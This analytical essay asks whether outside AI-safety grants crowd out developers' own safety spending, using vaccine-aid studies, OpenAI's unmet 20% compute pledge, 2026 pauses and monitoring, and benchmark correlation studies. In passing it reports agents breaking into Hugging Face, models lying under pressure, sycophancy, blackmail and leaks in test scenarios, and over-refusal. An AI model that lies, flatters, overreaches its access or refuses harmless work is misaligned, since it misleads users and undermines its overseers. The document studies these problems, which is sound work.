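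Ukraine, with a national income of $980 per person, qualified for Gavi aid, and the Philippines, at $1,050, did not. In 2000 Ukraine vaccinated 4% of its infants against hepatitis B and the Philippines 7%. In 2004 Gavi sent Ukraine enough hepatitis B vaccine for 81% of its infants. In 2005 Ukraine vaccinated 97% and the Philippines 49%. If every dose had reached a child who would otherwise have gone without, the gap would have been about 81 points instead of 48. The other 33 points represent vaccine that was wasted or that replaced doses Ukraine would have provided itself.

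Two countries are weak evidence, but the pattern was stronger across the whole sample. A typical country at the income line received enough hepatitis B vaccine for 66% of its infants each year, and its vaccination rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. Dykstra and colleagues found little sign of waste at the line, so nearly all of the vaccine replaced doses that the country would have supplied anyway. The estimated gain is imprecise, with a margin of error that includes 20 points. The published version, *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019), reports enough aid for roughly 75% of infants and a single-digit gain.

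Aid for some newer vaccines was more effective. When Gavi began, few developing countries were using the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia in children. A country at the eligibility line received enough Hib vaccine for about 35% of its infants, and coverage rose by around 16 percentage points, with no sign of displacement. A second method, which relies on stronger assumptions, suggests that supplying vaccine for every infant would raise Hib coverage by 72 points, and that aid for the rotavirus vaccine raised coverage about one for one. But these results aren't statistically significant in every version of the analysis, and aid for the pneumococcal vaccine, which was also new and expensive, showed little effect.

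Displacement changes which vaccine is the better buy. Hepatitis B vaccine cost about $0.30 per child in 2001, while the newer vaccines cost $3 to $7. If aid that supplied 66 children led to only 0.9 more being vaccinated, hepatitis B vaccine cost about $22 per additional child. If the Hib vaccine reached 16 additional children for every 35 supplied, it cost $7 to $15. The estimates are so noisy that this ranking could easily be wrong (a 20-point gain in vaccination would bring hepatitis B down to about $1), but the price per dose is still a poor guide to the cost of an additional vaccination.

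In 2000 the countries eligible for Gavi vaccinated only about 20% of infants against hepatitis B. Countries just above the income cutoff for eligibility then raised their coverage by about 43 percentage points without Gavi's help. The aid therefore displaced purchases that governments hadn't yet made. A safety funder who finds developers doing almost no work on a problem should ask whether they would take it up in the next few years anyway, especially if the problem is about to become commercially important.

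The study also weakens the case that giving goods instead of cash prevents displacement. A donor could have confirmed that almost every donated hepatitis B dose reached a child and still have added very few vaccinations. Donated GPU-hours could have the same problem.

These results cover only the richest countries that Gavi helped. Poorer countries had weaker programmes to displace, so the aid probably added more there. Gavi's bulk buying may also have lowered prices for countries it didn't support, in which case the comparison would understate Gavi's effect.

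### Money that sticks

In the budget models, a town treats a federal grant as extra income, spending a small part on public services and returning the rest to residents through lower taxes. Studies of American grants found that much more of the money stayed in the recipient's budget, which economists call the flypaper effect because money sticks where it lands. Batniji and Bendavid, who cite a 1995 review of the evidence by James Hines and Richard Thaler, report that state and local governments displaced between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar.

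At those rates, $100m of outside safety funding would add $25m to $90m to safety spending, compared with $5m in the model of the $10bn developer. Money might plausibly stick inside a company too, because a grant lets a safety team hire people whose jobs its manager will defend in the next budget.

Later research cast doubt on the flypaper effect. Brian Knight argued that states that want more roads also obtain larger federal highway grants, which makes the grants appear to cause the road building. After allowing for this, he found that states largely offset the grants by cutting their own highway spending. Nora Gordon found that federal money for schools in poor areas at first raised school spending by the full amount, but that local governments offset much of the increase within a few years.

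Gordon's result suggests that a funder who checks a developer's safety budget one year after a grant may miss displacement that happens later. The delay is also a reason to fund the work anyway, because if AI capabilities advance fast enough, two or three years of additional safety research may be most of what the funder wanted.

### From ministries to AI developers

In 2012, Gavi spent about six times as much on vaccines in eligible countries as those countries spent themselves, too much for any ministry to overlook. A safety funder is far smaller than a frontier developer, so any displacement would have to come from the research it funds rather than the size of its grants.

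A paper is also a weaker substitute for in-house research than one dose of vaccine is for another. Hepatitis B aid is therefore probably close to a worst case for safety grants. Aid that bypasses government budgets is a closer comparison, because most safety grants go to organisations other than the developers, and Van de Sijpe's estimates for such aid are encouraging. But he measured how government spending changes when donors pay for things like training, which may be a poor guide to competition between research teams.

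Where the freed money goes matters more in AI than in foreign aid. Batniji and Bendavid note that a government that displaces health aid might build a water treatment plant with the savings. They also cite a study in which aid that stayed in its intended sector did no more for growth or infant mortality than aid that governments had displaced. Safety funders can't assume that displacement is similarly harmless, because a developer may spend the freed money on a larger training run.

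It is also unknown whether displacement reverses when the money stops. Murray and colleagues make this point about health aid, and Lu and colleagues worry that countries could be left with low health spending once aid falls. A developer that closed a research team because an outside institute was doing the work might take a long time to rebuild it if the institute lost its funding.

### When the recipient is a charity

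Safety non-profits usually depend on grants and donations, so a new grant can displace money from their other supporters, either because donors see the grant and give less or because the charity does less fundraising. Andreoni and A. Abigail Payne used records from American charities to separate these explanations. They found that charities cut their fundraising after receiving government grants, and their later work attributed most of the fall in donations to those cuts.

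It can be sensible for a charity to cut fundraising after it receives a grant. Suppose a charity raises $5 for each $1 it spends on fundraising. It receives a $1m grant, spends $100,000 less on fundraising, and loses $500,000 in donations. It has $600,000 more for its work than before, and its staff spend less time asking for money. The donors it didn't ask still have their $500,000, and if they give it to another safety group, the field as a whole loses nothing.

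Most safety non-profits don't have thousands of small donors, so Andreoni and Payne's results fit them only loosely. A non-profit with four large funders may respond to a grant by sending one fewer application, and one of its funders may withdraw after learning of the grant. If that funder has a fixed budget for AI safety, it will probably support another safety project, but if it chooses between safety and unrelated causes, the money may leave the field.

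Funders sometimes withdraw together. Dykstra and colleagues cite research by Knack and others on countries that became too rich for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Other governments cut their aid to those countries too. If safety funders follow the largest one in the same way, a grant from Coefficient Giving could attract money to a non-profit, and a rejection could cost it more than the value of the grant. A funder can ask the others what they would do if it declined, although each has some reason to understate how much it would give.

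## What developers' own safety budgets show

Governments that received hepatitis B vaccine from donors put off buying it themselves, and AI developers may similarly be relying on outside safety research instead of funding their own. The evidence would be in their budgets, but developers publish little about them. Most of what outsiders know concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it comes from company announcements or from former staff who spoke anonymously.

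### How much there is to displace

Anthropic reported that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* put the company's compute bill at $8.95bn for the first half of the year, and Tom's Hardware reported that most of its compute goes to research and development. If "most" means anywhere from half to nearly all, and if the July week was typical, safety used roughly $270m to $540m of compute in those six months. Salaries would add to that.

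One developer's spending on safety compute is probably of the same order as the entire giving of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose expected $1bn for 2026 also covers courses and policy work. Outside money is tiny compared with developers' total spending, but not compared with their safety spending. Anthropic seems to have hundreds of millions of dollars a year in safety spending that it could cut.

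Cash does not limit that spending. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141bn and still has $131bn on hand. Howell found that grants helped companies short of cash the most, and Anthropic is not one of them. Chips are scarcer, and much of the computing capacity has to be booked years in advance. Within any one year, Anthropic is therefore mostly dividing a fixed pool, and safety teams get more only if other teams get less.

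Anthropic's public statements are vaguer than the 6%. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Those efforts include informing the public and arguing for regulation as well as research. Thezvi reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors and the public want to hear different things, so a safety figure that appeared in both the essay and the prospectus would be more believable than either statement alone.

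### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company.

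Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the company never kept the promise. His half-dozen sources, who knew the team's work, all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team had an ordinary compute allocation, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

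Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed three readings, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. The numbers are based on OpenAI having secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 and its total compute doubling every year after that. Percentages are shares of the company's total compute in the given year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
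|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| 5% every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Little at first, most in year 4 | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.8%) |

Under the first reading, OpenAI committed four times as much compute as under the other two. Even then, the pledge would have shrunk to a small share of OpenAI's total compute as the company grew rapidly, because the 20% applied only to compute it had secured by one date.

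According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, and on the company's oldest hardware. The figure comes from a profile of OpenAI's chief executive by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the profile. If the reported share counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, since older chips do less work.

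A figure of 1% to 2% falls well short of the first two readings but matches the first year of the third, so a defender of OpenAI could argue that the company hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. But the refused requests make it hard to believe that managers were saving a large allocation for later, and they closed the team before the fourth year.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose, and described an approach that relied more on testing the models it was building than on theories about later ones. In the New Yorker article, Altman said that much of traditional AI safety didn't suit his "vibes", though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent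 projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI did not dispute the compute figures in the reply to Leike or in its comments to the New Yorker.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. But one said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Several thought that without Sutskever the team had nobody with enough standing to win arguments over compute. This looks more like Redwood Research's picture, in which a company keeps a safety measure because a senior person insists on it, than like the budget model, in which a developer weighs safety against capabilities at the margin.

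Outside research isn't the cause of the shortfall in any of these accounts, so the case isn't an example of crowding out. It does suggest that outside money might have added most where a team's own allocation was small, because managers had little to take away in response. If an outside funder had given 10 units of compute to a team with 2, managers could have cancelled the team's own allocation and it would still have had 8 more than before, provided that they let it keep the gift. That condition would have been hard to enforce, because managers who refused the team's requests could also have moved donated chips into the general pool.

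Displacement could also have run in the opposite direction. Funders who trusted the 2023 announcement had good reason to expect the control of highly capable AI to soon become one of the best-funded problems in the field, and to spend their money elsewhere. Nobody appears to have checked whether any did.

The public learned about the shortage only because people talked about it. OpenAI had made that financially risky by requiring departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Similar shortfalls at other developers could easily have stayed private.

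### Pauses, monitors and transfers in 2026

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes two events behind the next large changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Then, on 7 August, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra were so strong that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in the company's own safety rules.

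OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, while staff strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

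A pause frees chips but doesn't necessarily move them to safety work. Chips in a single pool can also serve customers or train smaller models. OpenAI described some of what it ran instead, but not how much compute each use received.

The lasting cost is a new monitoring system for the riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI says it won't pass this on to customers. The figure is unrelated to the company's earlier 20% pledge, and it doesn't mean that a fifth of its compute goes to safety. If a developer spends $10bn on compute and monitors $1bn of it, monitoring costs $200m and adds 2% to the bill. If it monitors half, monitoring costs $1bn and adds 10%.

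In August Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, but by the autumn it had changed its position. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to control the pace of AI development and presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

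A transfer of this kind does more for the balance between safety and capabilities than a grant that funds the same number of people. Moving 100 people from capability teams to safety work narrows the gap in staff by 200, while a grant for 100 new safety researchers from outside the industry narrows it by 100. The benefit also depends on the skills of the people who move. An inference engineer can build a secure computing cluster at once but may need months to contribute to alignment research. Mathur's report doesn't give the number of people who moved to each of the four areas or the size of the teams they left.

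Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort, because a team in Superalignment's position could keep all its staff and still lose much of its capacity if it got less than its share of AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. Suppose a company with that ratio has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and an agent's workday counts the same as a person's. If everyone gets an equal share of the agents, safety has 10% of the company's research labour. If each safety researcher gets only half the average, safety has 100 human and 155 agent workdays out of 4,100, or about 6%.

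### Work that outsiders can't do for a developer

Much of what the two companies added in 2026 was security work and monitoring rather than research. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters and began replacing other companies' software with its own. OpenAI runs monitors. This work may prevent serious harm, but it protects one company's systems and produces little that other developers can use.

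Outside money can less easily displace a developer's spending on security and monitoring. A non-profit that publishes research every developer relies on still can't patch Anthropic's servers. Anthropic would also want much of the security work for commercial reasons, since its restricted clusters protect its algorithms from rivals as well as its models from theft. So when a developer's safety budget grows through security and monitoring, the part that outside grants could plausibly replace may not have grown.

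Outside research can still make this work cheaper, and a developer's safety spending then becomes a misleading measure of its safety effort. Suppose a developer spends $200m on monitoring its agents, and a $10m grant produces a method that halves the cost, so the developer now spends $100m for the same coverage. Its safety spending has fallen by $10 for every dollar of the grant, a displacement rate of 10, yet it monitors its agents as closely as before. A funder would call this a success if the developer then used the $100m it saved to monitor twice as much work, and a mixed result if it spent the money on training.

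Some safety effort never appears in a budget. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up. The company earned about $90m a day in the first half of 2026. If holding back a model cost it 1% of that for six weeks, it would lose about $38m, roughly the size of the Alignment Project's pool. The true cost could be much larger, or close to zero if customers keep using the older model.

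*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it starts. In October, the company had told investors that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month and described this as a business risk. It then presented a delay to the public as leadership on safety. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders cannot check the length of the delay without knowing the original plan.

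### One budget, many safety shares

The safety share a developer reports depends on what it counts as safety work. The table shows a hypothetical developer that spends $10bn on research and development. Each row counts one more kind of work as safety than the row above, but the developer's work stays the same.

| What the developer counts as safety | Total | Share of $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $200m | 2% |
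| … and evaluations | $300m | 3% |
| … and monitoring its own agents | $500m | 5% |
| … and security | $900m | 9% |
| … and studies of AI's effects on society | $950m | 9.5% |
| … and making its products more reliable | $1,450m | 14.5% |

The last two rows are plausible. Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200m commitment to work with governments on studying economic change, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That may be worth doing, but it doesn't make an AI system less likely to cause harm the way monitoring does. Reliability work can be classified as either safety or product improvement.

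The percentage also depends on which total the company divides by. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. A company that used half its compute to serve customers could report the same work as 3% of all its compute.

Definitions are most misleading when they change between two reports. Suppose the invented developer counted only the first three rows last year, and this year, after a security incident, it also counts security. Its safety share rises from 5% to 9%. If an outside funder had spent $100m on safety research in the meantime, it would look as if each outside dollar had drawn in $4 of the developer's own money, when only the definition had changed.

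The share devoted to safety can also fall without any loss of safety work. After OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment staff, some of them could have continued similar research on other teams under a different name. If safety mainly means testing current models, as Altman and Brockman proposed, OpenAI's safety effort may have shrunk less than the team's closure suggests. Someone who wants research on controlling much more capable systems would still count the closure as a loss.

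Under Anthropic's new rules, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the model is cleared for internal use. This exemption gives staff the same motive to relabel projects as the Chinese tax cut gave companies, because a project described as safety research gets the new model two weeks earlier. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line itself and hasn't said that anyone will check it. Part 2 suggests, though, that an evaluator could judge which side of the line a project falls on.

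### Whether grants move these budgets

OpenAI and Anthropic have attributed changes in their safety work to incidents, test results and stricter standards. Former OpenAI staff also cite internal politics. None of them cites outside grants, but this is only weak evidence against crowding out, because a manager who decides not to hire a team has no reason to announce it.

Such decisions could easily go unnoticed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose outside funders add $300m of safety research in a year, and five developers together cut their own by 40 cents for each dollar added. If they share the cut equally, each spends $24m less than it otherwise would have. The estimate above puts Anthropic's safety compute at $540m to $1.1bn a year, so its cut would be about 2% to 4% of that, too little to stand out in a fast-growing budget where spending is only approximately labelled as safety. Even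 at the budget model's displacement rate of 0.95, the cut would be only $57m per developer.

The kind of safety work that grew in 2026 also fits two explanations. OpenAI spent on monitoring and security after its agents broke into another company, as expected if incidents drive safety spending. But a developer that was leaving public research to others would also spend its own money on work they can't do for it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require separate figures for research and operations over several years.

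OpenAI's response fits the warning-sign argument, since the company did far more after a visible failure than before. Anthropic's fits less clearly, because Amodei says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay to pre-training. In September he had cited the speed of AI progress since the summer as one reason to slow down. If that is the main cause, a funder who prevents an embarrassing incident wouldn't remove the pressure on Anthropic, though OpenAI's breach may have influenced Anthropic's standards without anyone saying so.

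Competition can both encourage and discourage safety work. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which gives each a reason to limit safety work that slows it down. thezvi reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic took several modest steps on its own.

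Amodei also describes how one company's safety work can increase another's, the opposite of the free-riding in the budget model. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures, and a rival might advertise a practice without adopting it. Still, the mechanism is plausible in a market where a few hundred people are hard to replace. Grants might strengthen it, since researchers who could work at a well-funded non-profit can more easily turn a developer down.

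Ownership affects how much such pressures influence a company's safety budget. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to its *S-1/A-3*, and thezvi expects its founders to run it indefinitely. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle either to force a cut in safety spending or to stop the founders from making one.

Evaluators who work inside a developer could produce better evidence. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported that the capability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. Evaluators with the same access could record safety work every quarter, using one fixed definition that separates research from security and monitoring, and compare the quarters before and after a large increase in outside funding. Outsiders might still see little of the result, because Anthropic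 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

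## Benchmark studies: does safety progress differ from capability progress?

A developer's safety budget doesn't show what the money achieved. The closest thing to a measure of results is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. If safety scores rise mainly because models become more capable, a funder who pays to raise them may be buying progress that would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (July 2024) measured how closely safety and capability scores move together.

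### One capability score from twelve tests

The researchers tested 26 chat models, which developers had trained to converse and follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. Anyone could download the models, which ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

They ran each model on twelve capability tests, such as MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted average on which the models differ most. That average, the model's capability score, ran from −7.56 for the smallest chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

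The researchers then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scoring where necessary so that a higher number meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between safety scores and capability scores. They also correlated safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, in this case the rankings of the 26 chat models by capability and by safety. It equals 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (26 × 675), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. At 0.9, a model's safety rank is typically about three places from its capability rank, compared with about eleven places at 0. If the scores are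 roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.9 also means that the more capable of two randomly chosen models has the better safety score about 86% of the time.

A correlation of 0.9 doesn't mean capability causes 90% of safety. It also doesn't measure how much safety improves, since a benchmark on which every model scores between 50 and 52 could still have a 0.9 correlation with capability. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Correlations between pairs of capability tests in the study averaged 0.68, and the researchers called anything below 0.4 low.

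### What rose with capability and what didn't

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The table gives the main results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
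| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
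| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but behaved worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. The researchers suggest this difference between knowledge and behaviour may be a pattern, but warn against relying on it without measurement.

The weapons result is negative almost by design, because the benchmark tests hazardous knowledge and then inverts the score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that such tests assess the potential to cause harm, so GPT-5 may score worse than GPT-2 simply because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't.

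The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, while model B is right 95% of the time and always 80% confident. A is perfectly calibrated and B is off by 15 points. But B has the better Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, because it is rarely wrong. It scores 0.07 to A's 0.24, and lower is better. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric that measures only the calibration gap.

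Companies can also report the part of a safety benchmark that correlates with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the evidence doesn't support any answer about a person, and clear ones, which its designers added to check reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the clear ones. Google DeepMind had presented results on the clear questions as a safety measure.

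### Paying for what scaling would deliver

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, draw a lesson for funders from these results. If a safety property improves as models grow, larger models will probably bring it without special effort, so safety money should go to problems that persist or get worse with scale. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that methods exploiting growing computing power tend to overtake clever methods designed for a fixed amount of it.

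Gavi had this problem with hepatitis B vaccine, which countries would soon have bought themselves. The problem adds to displacement. Customers want accurate answers, so a developer has commercial reasons to pay for work that raises TruthfulQA scores, and even if it pays for none, the next model will probably score higher.

Grant competitions can make the problem worse. *Safetywashing* notes that researchers seeking grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work, and that readers tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. When a safety benchmark tracks capability, an applicant can easily support such a claim by training a better model and reporting its higher safety score.

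But a ranking of models can't show what a particular project achieved. In this invented example, a grant pays for a training method that researchers then try on two generations of model.

| | Safety score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 70 |
| Current model with the method | 70 | 70 |
| Next model | 70 | 80 |
| Next model with the method | 78 | 80 |

The method raises safety by 10 points on the current model without making it more capable, and it still adds 8 points on the next one. If it added only 1 point to the next model, scaling would have replaced most of its benefit, and the grant would mainly have bought the improvement one generation early. If it raised the current model's capability from 70 to 75, there would be a capability spillover. A funder needs all four rows to tell these cases apart. A study of only the two untreated models would show that safety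 rises with capability, which might lead the funder to reject the grant.

The 2024 study is therefore much more relevant to additionality than to spillover. It shows that capability progress often raises safety scores, but it doesn't measure whether safety research raises capabilities. Work on a benchmark that correlates weakly with capabilities can still produce a technique that makes models much more useful.

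### When the correlation misleads

A commenter on the summary objected that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The commenter added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, the weapons benchmark would show a positive correlation. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models that had received safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the set of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist.

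The correlations in the study's appendix vary greatly with the set of models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models. For human-written jailbreaks, it was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. Small differences are also unreliable, since two unrelated rankings of 26 models would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 one time in twenty. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of one family, Qwen-1.5, so the effective sample was even smaller.

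A correlation can also change direction as models improve. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more human misconceptions, but even larger models then did better. A funder who had chosen the problem because scaling made it worse would later have seen scaling improve it. adamk and colleagues think the same could happen with sycophancy.

A vital property can improve with capability and still not improve enough. Suppose an AI system must score 99% on some test before it can safely control a power grid, and three successive generations of models score 70%, 80% and 90%. The score correlates perfectly with capability, but the third generation is still unsafe for the job. If developers plan to deploy it anyway, work that closes the gap is valuable, even though a fifth or sixth generation might have closed it without that work.

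The study's verdict on scalable oversight seems too harsh for a similar reason. This field seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. *Safetywashing* treats GPQA and QuALITY as oversight benchmarks, finds that they measure capability, and concludes that many oversight methods are repackaged capability work. This criticism is fair for a project whose only result is a higher model score. But GPQA's creators also wanted questions hard enough to test whether people could get reliable answers from a system that knew more than they did. The relevant result of such a test is how often people reach the right answer with the AI's help, which the model's unaided score doesn't measure.

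The analysis also leaves out diagnostic benchmarks, which test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability. Their scores should correlate with capability. A funder who pays for a test of hacking skill wants the score to rise as models get better at hacking, so a strong correlation is no reason to refuse the grant.

### Newer models, same confusion

The 2024 study left out most commercial models, and the models it did test are now old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a larger retest. It tested 53 open and commercial models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them presented as measures of safety. It then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably, leaving 48.

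Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure and compared correlations within and between the groups, instead of calculating a single capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

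This supports the 2024 finding that capability drives many safety scores, but it also shows that two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, often rank models quite differently. A funder who hears that a project "improved fairness" therefore learns little without knowing which benchmark the researchers used.

A model's accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, can reflect its reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both count as the same error. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies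 report when they release a model.

In one version of their analysis, Desai and colleagues could predict which benchmarks agreed with each other from whether a language model graded the answers, but not from whether the benchmarks shared a concept. A project that reports gains on two benchmarks graded by language models may have found a style of answer that those models score highly.

Refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests, stood out as measuring something separate from capability. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmless requests. A grant that raises a refusal score may therefore have made the model more cautious about everything. A funder could easily check for this by asking for both scores.

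### Lying and misbehaving agents

If TruthfulQA mostly measures knowledge, a test of lying has to separate a model's statements from its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) established each model's belief by asking it a neutral factual question several times, then pressured it to say otherwise, for instance in a press statement. It counted a lie when the statement contradicted the belief.

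Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Among the leading models of the time, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Simple interventions, including one that alters a model's internal activity, improved honesty somewhat. This looks like a good problem for safety funders to support, because scaling didn't solve it and research helped.

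Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, though. Ren and colleagues don't count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, so a small model that knows little can appear honest. Richard Ren also led the 2024 study, so the two results don't come from independent teams.

Tests of AI agents give less consistent results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, so more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers expanded the second test to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true value might not have changed.

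Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

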